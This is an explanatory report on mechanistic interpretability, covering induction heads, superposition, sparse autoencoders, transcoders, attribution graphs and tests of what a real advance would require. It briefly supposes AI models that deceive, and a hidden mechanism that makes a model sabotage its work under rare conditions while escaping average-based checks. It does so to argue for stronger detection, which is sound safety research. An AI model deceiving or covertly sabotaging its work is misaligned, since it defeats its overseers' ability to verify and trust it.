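# What a fundamental advance in understanding large neural networks would require

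## What is inside a large neural network, and why is it hard to understand?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them over an enormous number of examples until the outputs are good. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Anyone with a copy of a model can inspect all its weights and record every number it computes. But for most of what large models do, no one can explain how those numbers produce the behaviour.

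Mechanistic interpretability is the field that works on this gap. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an early paper in the field on language models, compares the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The transformer is the network design behind most large language models, and its parts are few enough to go through one by one.

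### One token's path through a transformer

If a text contains the words "I always enjoyed visiting Aunt Sally" and "Aunt" appears again some sentences later, a sensible guess for the next token is "Sally". This example comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the field.

The model first looks up the second "Aunt" in a table that holds one list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's embedding is the same whatever the surrounding text. It becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a list of numbers that every later layer reads from and adds to. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.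 A layer's contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

Each layer then does two things. Its attention heads move information between positions. For the current position, a head divides its attention among that position and the earlier ones, in shares that sum to 1. It takes the stream at each of these positions, passes it through fixed matrices, and adds the results together in proportion to the shares. In symbols, if *x*ⱼ is the stream at position *j*, the head adds

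*W*_O Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *W*_V *x*ⱼ

to the stream at position *i*. *W*_V and *W*_O are matrices of weights, and *A*ᵢⱼ is the share that position *i* gives to position *j*. The shares come from a separate calculation, which scores how well a "query" vector computed at position *i* matches a "key" vector computed at position *j*. Where the information comes from and what the head copies are therefore separable matters, and a researcher can study one without the other.

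Predicting "Sally" takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about the previous token into each position, so the stream at "Sally" records that "Aunt" came before it. At the second "Aunt", the later head's query matches that record, so the head attends mostly to "Sally" and copies that token's identity forward. Researchers call the later head an induction head. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as one would expect if one layer has to prepare what the next one uses.

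The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), comes after the attention heads and works on each position separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), like most of the literature on transformers, uses "neurons" to mean this layer's hidden units. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a non-linear function to it, producing a single number called the neuron's activation. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many recent models use a more elaborate function that also allows negative activations. Since positive and negative activations can have different effects, some researchers treat each sign as a separate unit, called a neuron pole.

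An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, and GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. Its smaller predecessor, GPT-2 XL, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and today's largest models have millions.

A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities, and if the model predicts correctly, "Sally" gets the highest one. Part of the answer may come directly from the embedding, which also reaches the unembedding through the stream without passing through any layer. This direct path can store simple facts about which token tends to follow which, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

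### Why full access is not yet understanding

The numbers in this account are either weights or activations. Weights are fixed once training ends, and the model uses them to compute new activations for each input. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The vector is part of the weights, so anyone who has the weights can inspect it without running the model. The activation determines how much of the vector is added, and it depends on the input text.

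Understanding a network requires both its weights and its activations. The weights show what a neuron can add, but they do not directly show when it will add it, because its input depends on everything the earlier layers have computed. Recorded activations do show when, but only for the texts that researchers have tried, and they cannot try every possible text. Olah (2023) points out in *Interpretability Dreams* that the space of possible activations has exponential volume, so researchers have to break it into parts that they can reason about separately.

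A compiled program, like a neural network, is fully open to inspection. Anyone can list its instructions, run it and watch the memory change. But the names, the comments and often the division into functions are gone, so even a perfect list of instructions does not show that a certain stretch of them sorts a customer list. Someone who understands the program has a shorter, higher-level description that is true of the instructions. Olah defends starting at the lowest level by arguing that programmers do not think in assembly instructions but can, with effort, use them to check any higher-level claim.

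However, the comparison makes a network seem easier to understand than it is, in at least three ways. First, somebody usually wrote the binary's source code, so a readable version has existed. Engineers design a network's layers and its training, but not the weights that result. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes networks as "grown, like a plant, rather than constructed, like a bridge". We can therefore hope that a compact, readable description of a network exists, but the analogy doesn't show that one does.

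Second, a variable in a program has an address, but an entry in the residual stream has no comparable identity. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with different numbers in every entry but exactly the same behaviour. (They set aside a rescaling step at the start of each layer, which complicates this slightly.) So it makes no sense to ask what the 417th entry stands for, unless there is some further reason to single it out. Neurons are different because the non-linear function acts on each neuron's number separately, so a rotation would change the result. Researchers call this a privileged basis. It makes sense to ask what a single neuron means, although it may not mean anything.

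The third difference is crowding in the stream. In a 50-layer transformer, the first 25 layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has entries, and so do the last 25. All these neurons communicate through the stream, so the information they pass on must somehow share its entries.

### Features, circuits and two basic tests

The usual candidate for a better unit than a single entry of the stream is the feature, a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents. A feature might be a curve at a certain angle in an image model, or grammatical number or gender in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", which is well-known evidence that gender may be a direction in the space of vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume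 and colleagues, 2022) generalises from such cases to the view that a network represents each feature as a direction, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

Researchers have found it harder to agree on an exact definition of a feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the units of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. The two definitions could easily give different answers in a particular case, and the second refers to a network that nobody may ever build.

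A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The two attention heads that produce "Sally" form one.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that appear unrelated. The standard example, from an image model, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron can look polysemantic from its inputs but have the same effect on the output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper in the first and John the Evangelist in the second.

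One of two tests that recur throughout the field is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's activity to see what changes. Tigges and colleagues, for example, studied a model that sends each token through a few selected groups of neurons and one further group that is active on every token. In the selected groups, they kept only the most strongly active neurons in each layer on each token and set the others to zero. They left the further group unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected groups raised the loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) by 2.9 percent. This indicates that the silenced neurons mattered little to the predictions on the texts tested, but it does not show what the remaining 320 were computing.

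The second test is the probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to detect a chosen property, without altering the network. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but Sawant and Krejčí stress that it doesn't show how the model uses it. Probes can also mislead, as in Olah's example of an image model that might have separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer just before the one that detects dog heads. Snout, fur and eyes together predict a dog's head very well, so a probe on the earlier layer will find a "dog head detector" there, although the network doesn't detect dog heads until the next layer.

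### The superposition hypothesis

Bereska and Gavves list several possible reasons why a neuron might respond to both cats and cars. The features might have directions that do not line up with the neurons. Noise during training, such as the common practice of switching off random neurons, might also lead the network to spread each feature over several neurons. The most influential explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Others had suggested this earlier, but in 2022 Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks and worked out when it happens.

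A case with three features, A, B and C, and only two numbers to store them in is small enough to do by hand. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between neighbours:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Adding up the arrows of the active features stores them as a pair of numbers. Taking the dot product of that pair with a feature's arrow reads the feature back. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. If only A is active, the readout is therefore 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. The −0.5 values are interference, which comes from fitting three arrows into a plane. A ReLU at the end sets both of them to 0, which makes the readout perfect.

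| Active features | Stored pair | Readout of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The method begins to fail when two features are active. Each should read 1 but loses 0.5 to interference from the other, and the ReLU cannot correct this because the resulting values are positive. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and the stored pair is the same as when no features are active.

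So the scheme helps only if the features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then only about 1 in 100 of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one, and the average squared error, summed over the three features, is about 0.00015. The alternative is to give A and B a number each and ignore C. This produces an error of 1 whenever C occurs, or 0.01 on average, which is more than sixty times the error from sharing. But if each feature is present half the time, the average error is 0.56 with sharing and 0.5 without it, so the network would do better not to share.

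Trained networks behaved in this way too. Elhage and colleagues gave small networks 20 features of differing importance and only five dimensions to store them in. Without a ReLU, the network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With a ReLU, it did the same when the features were often active, but it stored more of them as they became rarer, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. In other runs, with equally important features, the arrows formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle of the worked example.

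The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons could in principle hold many more features than neurons, each interfering only slightly with the others. But storing features this way makes the layer harder to interpret. Even in the small example, the second stored number goes up with B, goes down with C, and does not respond to A. A researcher who studied that number alone would find two unrelated meanings and no sign of the third feature.

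From the start, Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Many researchers still adopted the hypothesis as a working assumption. As late as July 2025, Olah, Turner and Conerly, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treated a version of it about weights as a central obstacle to explaining more than one example at a time. The hypothesis is now in dispute. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons, though he offers his own account as a working hypothesis.

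If features do share neurons in this way, researchers must first recover the hidden directions. Sparse autoencoders, secondary networks that rewrite activations in terms of a large learned dictionary, are designed to do this. If features mostly do not share neurons, researchers may be able to interpret the neurons directly. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worries that even this might not be enough, Hindustan Times reports. Researchers could understand some of what a neuron does and still miss the rest, in his view, because a neuron that recognises pointed objects could play a quite different part when it fires together with another.

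## What would count as a fundamental advance?

Researchers agree that they do not understand large networks, but they mean different things by "understanding." Four statements of aims published between 2023 and 2025 show how much their goals differ.

### What researchers say they want

Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wants a microscopic theory, an account of features, weights and circuits that is secure enough to check larger claims against. He argues that statements about a small enough circuit become questions of mathematical reasoning. With enough effort, people might break down a statement about a whole model into many statements about such circuits.

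He is thinking of physics, where the ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to molecules. The law works until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting that exception takes a theory of molecules. His best example from neural networks is the induction head, the kind of attention head that produced "Sally". When a language model develops induction heads during training, they can cause a visible bump in its loss curve. A mechanism made of a few attention heads can therefore explain an irregularity in a measurement of the whole model.

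Olah would ultimately like to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim must hold in the worst case, including on inputs that nobody has tried, whereas machine learning normally works with averages over a set of inputs. He suggests that researchers might be able to go through a complete list of a model's features one by one, but he calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

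In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the goal as an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very likely find a wide range of problems in a leading model, such as a tendency to deceive or a weakness that lets users trick it. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor might before and after treatment. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, but Amodei bet that a true MRI, one that works even on very advanced AI, would take five to ten years. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought extremely capable systems could exist as early as 2026 or 2027.

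The broadest list of what remains unsolved comes from 29 researchers at companies, universities and non-profit organisations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. They divide the work into three steps and find open problems in each:

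- Decomposition, or dividing the network into parts. There is no agreed way to do this.
- Description, or saying what each part does. The commonest method is to look for a common theme in the texts that activate a part most strongly. But this often produces plausible descriptions even for directions that a researcher has picked arbitrarily.
- Validation, or checking the description. Researchers have often treated a hypothesis as if it were a conclusion.

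They also warn of "streetlight interpretability". Researchers have mostly chosen tasks that are simple to define and study, so their successes make the general problem look easier than it is.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao proposes the most ambitious aim, which is to understand networks fully. Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving his personal opinion, concedes that "full understanding" has no precise definition and may not be possible. He compares it to using a debugger. A programmer who prints a few values while a program runs learns a little each time and may be misled, whereas a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to look very different from today's models, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will fail. One reply to his post objects that no human could keep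 all the detail in mind. In the same month, Nanda's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more directly practical problems.

Some of these aims are more demanding than others. A hospital scanner can find a tumour without a theory of every cell. Similarly, a scan that usually catches deception would be a great success by Amodei's standard, but it would not justify Olah's "never". The definition in *Open Problems* is even more permissive. Because it uses the word "or", a practical success can count as understanding even if nobody can predict what the model will do on an unfamiliar input.

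### Gao's two metrics

Gao proposes measuring progress despite the missing definition, using metrics that existing methods are far from satisfying. He describes one metric for features and one for circuits.

The metric for features asks whether people can really explain when a feature is active. Suppose a researcher believes that a certain feature responds to words for dogs. The procedure would go as follows:

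1. Write the explanation down: "active on words for dogs".
2. Give the explanation and a text to a person or another model, who has to guess the feature's activation on every token without seeing the real values. For "the old terrier slept", the guesses might be 0, 0, 3, 0, where the real values were 0, 0.2, 3.1, 0.4.
3. Put the guesses into the network in place of the real values, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
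4. Measure how much worse the network's predictions become.

If the model's predictions hardly change when a researcher replaces a feature's activations with the values its explanation predicts, the explanation has captured what the later layers use. Much worse predictions suggest that the small values the explanation left out may have mattered. The test is easy to pass for one feature, because a single feature rarely has much effect on the overall loss. It is far harder to pass when every feature in every layer is replaced at once, since each layer then receives the errors of all the layers before it.

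A researcher studying circuits picks a behaviour, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and proposes a circuit that produces it. They then replace each activation outside the circuit with its average value and check whether the model still gives the right answer. If it does, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, at least on the prompts tested.

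The choice of average affects how strict the test is. An average over many sentences about Mary, John and the like still carries whatever those sentences have in common, such as mentioning two people and ending just before a name, and a circuit could rely on this shared information without anyone noticing. Gao reports that his team averaged over the whole range of text that a model trains on, which removes much more of this information and makes the test slightly stricter. He considers it weaker than causal scrubbing, one of the more formal tests of faithfulness, which swaps in activations that come from other inputs but should make no difference if the explanation is right.

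He does see progress. In 2022, the best-known circuit for the Mary-and-John task contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left the MLP layers unexplained. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did this in new models that it had trained to be easier to interpret, so, as he acknowledges, the two results are not directly comparable.

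Despite this, Gao states that the strongest metrics researchers can devise "give a score of precisely zero" for every existing technique. The post includes no table of scores, so readers can't check this claim. An explanation that scores zero may also still be partly true, depending on where the scale begins. But researchers fall back on weaker metrics because a metric that gives every method a zero can't show which is better. Gao thinks progress consists of moving to stricter metrics over time, but he points out that researchers have little incentive to do this, because a result on a stricter metric may look no more impressive than an older result on an easier one.

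### Five tests

The four statements overlap enough to yield a set of tests for any claimed advance. The grouping is this report's own, since none of the statements contains such a list.

1. Coverage: how much of the model's computation does the explanation account for?
2. Prediction: does it correctly foretell what the model will do on new inputs?
3. Assurance: is there good reason to believe that nothing important is missing?
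4. Transfer: does it carry over to other models?
5. Advantage: does it achieve something that simpler tools cannot?

Coverage is hard to measure. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more. By those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3 percent, though the billion is only an estimate. Counting features also doesn't show how much each one contributes to the model's behavior. Running the model on the explained portion alone, as Gao's metrics do, is more informative. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million dictionary items. The resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. This test measures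 only what the dictionary can reproduce, not whether anyone understands the items in it.

An explanation may also fit the cases that suggested it and then fail elsewhere, so prediction needs its own test. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task but match it poorly on individual examples. It would be more convincing to use the explanation to construct an input that should make the model fail, and then confirm that it does. The researchers who found the Mary-and-John circuit did this for their own task, but nobody can yet do it for an arbitrary behaviour of a large model.

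An explanation can score well on coverage and prediction and still omit something important. Suppose a mechanism matters on only one token in a million, and deleting it raises the loss on that token by 10. The average loss then rises by 0.00001, which hardly anyone would notice. If that mechanism makes the model sabotage its work under rare conditions, an explanation could leave it out and still seem practically complete. Assurance, the test that Olah's "never" depends on, therefore requires an argument that the list of mechanisms is complete, and a high average score is not such an argument.

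Transfer can mean that a method works on other models, or that a finding holds in them. Sharkey and colleagues note that the vast majority of research has covered just three families, one of image models and two of text models, so it is uncertain how far either kind of transfer extends. For Olah, what the field can become depends on whether different networks learn the same features. If they do, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If not, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

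Individual parts may not transfer from one model or training run to another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite studies in which models of different sizes, or at different stages of training, used much the same algorithm but implemented it with different components. They also cite a study of sparse autoencoders in which separate training runs produced different individual features, although the spaces those features occupied were reproducible. They therefore recommend treating the choice of basic unit as a hypothesis and looking for whatever stays the same when the model or the training run changes.

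Advantage is the most debatable of the five, because an explanation could be true and still have no practical use. But Amodei has practical aims, as do Sharkey and colleagues, and if a method finds a fault that no other method can, sceptics have something to check. Sharkey and colleagues report complaints that researchers in the field have left out simpler baselines and judged their tools by their own standards. They also quote the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who objects that when the real concern is fairness or safety, focusing on interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem. They don't think interpretability must always beat other approaches, since it may add to them, but they concede that it has produced few tools that make leading systems safer in practice.

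### More labels, or a different conclusion

An improvement on these tests could be useful without being fundamental. Suppose researchers used the method behind the 30 million features to find and label 300 million. The larger catalogue would cover more of the model. But if the researchers found no mechanism for helping people build a biological weapon, they still could not conclude that the model had none, because they would not know how many features remained or whether those resembled the ones they had found.

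Now suppose that someone proves a list of the model's parts to be complete, so that its behaviour on every input follows from the parts listed. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that even basic descriptions of the parts might then be enough to recognise that none has to do with such weapons, an idea known as enumerative safety. This would be a fundamental advance because people could conclude that the whole model has no such part, rather than only that they haven't found one. Labelling more parts would not justify that conclusion without some independent reason to think that the list was complete.

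Besides the complete list of a model's parts, researchers would need to know how the parts interact. A model could give dangerous help by combining ordinary knowledge of chemistry with an ordinary ability to plan, even if no single part looked dangerous.

By this standard, Gao's smaller circuits are important but not yet fundamental. They cover only selected behaviours, and Gao says that randomly chosen neurons and connections from the same models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. He also hopes for an "interpretable GPT-1", named after OpenAI's first GPT model. That would come much closer because it would explain an entire language model, even if a small one.

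### Does the field have a paradigm?

In many sciences, researchers mostly agree on which questions matter and what counts as an answer. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, called such a shared framework a paradigm. In his account, scientists solve puzzles within a paradigm until too many anomalies accumulate, and the resulting crisis ends when they adopt a new paradigm. In 2023, Olah called interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it did not yet have its first paradigm. Sharkey and colleagues likewise see an "absence of paradigmatic clarity" about which goals to pursue and how to grade success.

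Their lead author has since argued the opposite in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025), a post based on a talk at Google DeepMind. Sharkey contends that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. The field took from them the idea that networks represent things, the idea that a representation can extend over many neurons, and the practice of ablation. Neuroscientists had reported neurons with mixed responses perhaps as early as 1998, long before researchers studying artificial networks treated polysemantic neurons as a crisis.

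Sharkey admits that this depends on one's point of view, and that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. The two sides also agree on more than the labels suggest, because he does not think the inherited paradigm is a good one, since it has not helped neuroscientists understand brains very well.

His own definition of a paradigm includes standards for what counts as a legitimate contribution. The field has such a standard, since researchers have long accepted evidence that some part of a network seems to take part in an interesting computation. But it lacks an agreed standard for when an explanation is correct, and work from 2026 suggests that this has not changed. Hu and colleagues find no general logic for moving from interpretability results to claims about mechanisms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*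 (2026) describes the field as largely qualitative and more dependent on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none satisfies all three, with sparse autoencoders failing on reproducibility.

Without a standard, it is risky to judge an advance by how well it fits the prevailing view of what networks consist of. The five tests avoid this risk because they apply equally to explanations based on neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights.

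Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that networks contain interpretable structure, mainly by studying individual neurons. The second began in 2022 with the work on superposition and came to centre on sparse autoencoders. He believes it entered a crisis in 2025. Small autoencoders miss features, larger ones find features that can be divided further, and attempts to use autoencoders for practical tasks have had mixed results. His team is developing a rival approach, so he has an interest in declaring the old one exhausted, but he acknowledges that researchers are still making real progress with it.

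## How much do learned features and circuit diagrams explain?

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the Mary-and-John circuit by hand, before most of today's tools existed. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. To prefer "Mary" to "John", the model only has to identify which name occurs twice and choose the other, which is roughly what the circuit computes.

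A few heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before and record where. Another group of heads, at the final word "to", reads this record and uses it to change the queries of the "name movers", heads that copy the name they attend to into the output. The name movers then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

Wang and colleagues found these connections by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a Mary-and-John sentence, but replaced one head's contribution to one later component with its contribution from a run on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped, that connection carried information needed for the task.

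The finished circuit has 26 heads. The test replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, then measured the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John". The gap averages 3.56 in the whole model, and the circuit alone reaches 87 percent of that. However, a version without several of these heads did about as well, so the score can't show that a circuit is complete. Removing all the name movers shrank the gap by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over their function.

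They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model to see whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and the model did behave alike when the heads were chosen at random. But when they searched deliberately, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the original gap.

The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, but the model can't do the task if all of them are removed together, though it can if any one after the first is removed. The 87 percent figure covers only the choice between two names. The model gives "Mary" an average probability of 49 percent, and the circuit does not explain why the model expects a name to come next.

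The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. Inserting a sentence about John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

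### Sparse autoencoders

An attention head is a large part that may do many unrelated jobs, and MLP neurons often look polysemantic. Many researchers have therefore turned to smaller parts that a second network learns. A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which takes an activation vector *x* and computes a strength for each item in a dictionary, and a decoder, which adds the items together in those strengths. Leaving out constant terms,

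*f* = ReLU(*E x*)

*x̂* = *D f*

*E* and *D* are matrices of weights, and each column of *D* is one item's direction. Training adjusts both matrices to make this loss as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which favours descriptions that use few items, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The dictionary usually has many more items than *x* has entries. Without the penalty, countless dictionaries would reconstruct *x* equally well, and most would mean nothing to a reader.

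The three arrows from the superposition example show how the two terms interact. Suppose training has found the arrows, so that each dictionary item uses its own arrow for both reading and writing, and let λ be 0.1. If only A is active, the encoder computes strengths of 1, 0 and 0, the decoder returns the stored pair exactly, and the loss is the penalty of 0.1. If A and B are both active, the strengths are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The decoder returns only half of the stored pair, so the squared error is 0.25 and the total loss, including the penalty of 0.1, is 0.35.

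Even with A alone, the reconstruction would not be perfect after training. Lowering A's strength from 1 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the loss falls. Researchers call this effect shrinkage. The objective therefore produces some error even when the dictionary contains exactly the right items.

To find out whether the error matters, researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace *x* with *x̂*, and run the remaining layers. They often compare the resulting loss with the loss when they replace *x* with zeros. In a hypothetical example, if the original loss is 2.0, the reconstruction gives 2.1 and zeros give 7.0, the autoencoder has recovered 98 percent of what the layer contributes. The remaining gap can still matter a lot, as it did in the GPT-4 experiment described earlier, because developers of large models use a great deal of computing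 power to reduce the loss by small amounts.

A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the dictionary items are the model's own parts, because autoencoders can find plausible items even in networks with random weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) discusses other known problems, including duplicate items and "dead" items that are never active.

### Transcoders and the replacement model

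An autoencoder breaks up the activations at one point in the model but doesn't show how the model computed them. A transcoder comes closer to showing this. It learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, again with only a few dictionary items active at a time, so it can replace the layer.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each dictionary item, which they call a feature, reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If *x*ₖ is the stream at layer *k*, the features there have the activations

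*a*ₖ = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ *x*ₖ)

and the predicted MLP output at layer *l* is

*ŷ*ₗ = Σₖ *D*ₖₗ *a*ₖ

where the sum runs over all layers up to and including *l*. The JumpReLU function sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. As with an autoencoder, the loss combines squared error with a sparsity penalty, although this penalty levels off for strongly active features.

The largest transcoder for a small research model with 18 layers had 10 million features, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million. With these transcoders, an average of 88 features per token were active in the small model and 235 in Haiku. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the small model and 21.7 percent for Haiku.

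Ameisen and colleagues substitute the transcoder for all the MLP layers at once and call the result a replacement model. For the small model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the prompts tested. They chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 percent confident, which excludes easy tokens, so the figure might be higher on ordinary text. The test is also hard because errors accumulate across the layers, but it is the right test if the aim is an explanation that can be used without the original model.

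### How to build an attribution graph

If the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original, a diagram of how it works may not explain the original's answer. Ameisen and colleagues address this by building a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record how its attention heads divided their attention, the values used in each layer's rescaling step, and the transcoder's error at every layer and token. In the local model, they hold the attention and rescaling values fixed and add the errors back in.

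The local model's output then matches the original's exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. Even a very bad transcoder would produce the same match, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

Fixing these values also makes it easy to calculate one feature's contribution to another, which is the first feature's activation times a weight. Suppose a late feature receives input from a feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, from another with activation 3 and weight 0.4, and from an error term of −0.3. Its total input is 2 + 1.2 − 0.3 = 2.9, and it is active if its threshold is below 2.9. An attribution graph shows the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the most likely outputs as nodes, with these contributions as the edges between them. Error nodes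 have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It scales the edges into each node so that their sizes sum to 1, and puts them into a matrix *A*. The sum *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. The algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Researchers still have to label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand, and they may leave out parts that seem obvious. Lindsey, one of the paper's lead authors, and his colleagues estimate that a trained person can usually get the overall picture in an hour or two.

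The graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features' activations in the original and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They usually hold the attention shares fixed in these tests too, and some effects on features in the layers they change match the graph automatically. Changes in what the model writes are therefore better evidence.

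### How Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case study, the researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since the model produces one token at a time, one might expect it to look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line.

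The attribution graph for "rabbit" suggested that the model starts choosing the word well before the end of the line. At the line break before the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". These then raise the score of "rabbit" at the end of the line. In a second graph, for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features contributed to features for comparisons. This suggests that the planned word also influences the words leading up to it.

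They then intervened in the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". They also replaced the "rabbit" and "habit" features with "green" features at one token at a time, which affected the last word only at the line break. When they activated the "rabbit" or "green" features in each of 25 random poems, the line ended with the chosen word in 70 percent of cases.

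This is strong evidence that something at the line break helps determine the last word, because the interventions changed the original model's output. A simpler method might not have suggested looking at a line break. The evidence is weaker about how the model usually writes poetry. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan. Activating "green" after a line ending in "light" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", so the intervention can override the rhyme. Its success in the 25 poems therefore doesn't show that the model's normal planning works the same way.

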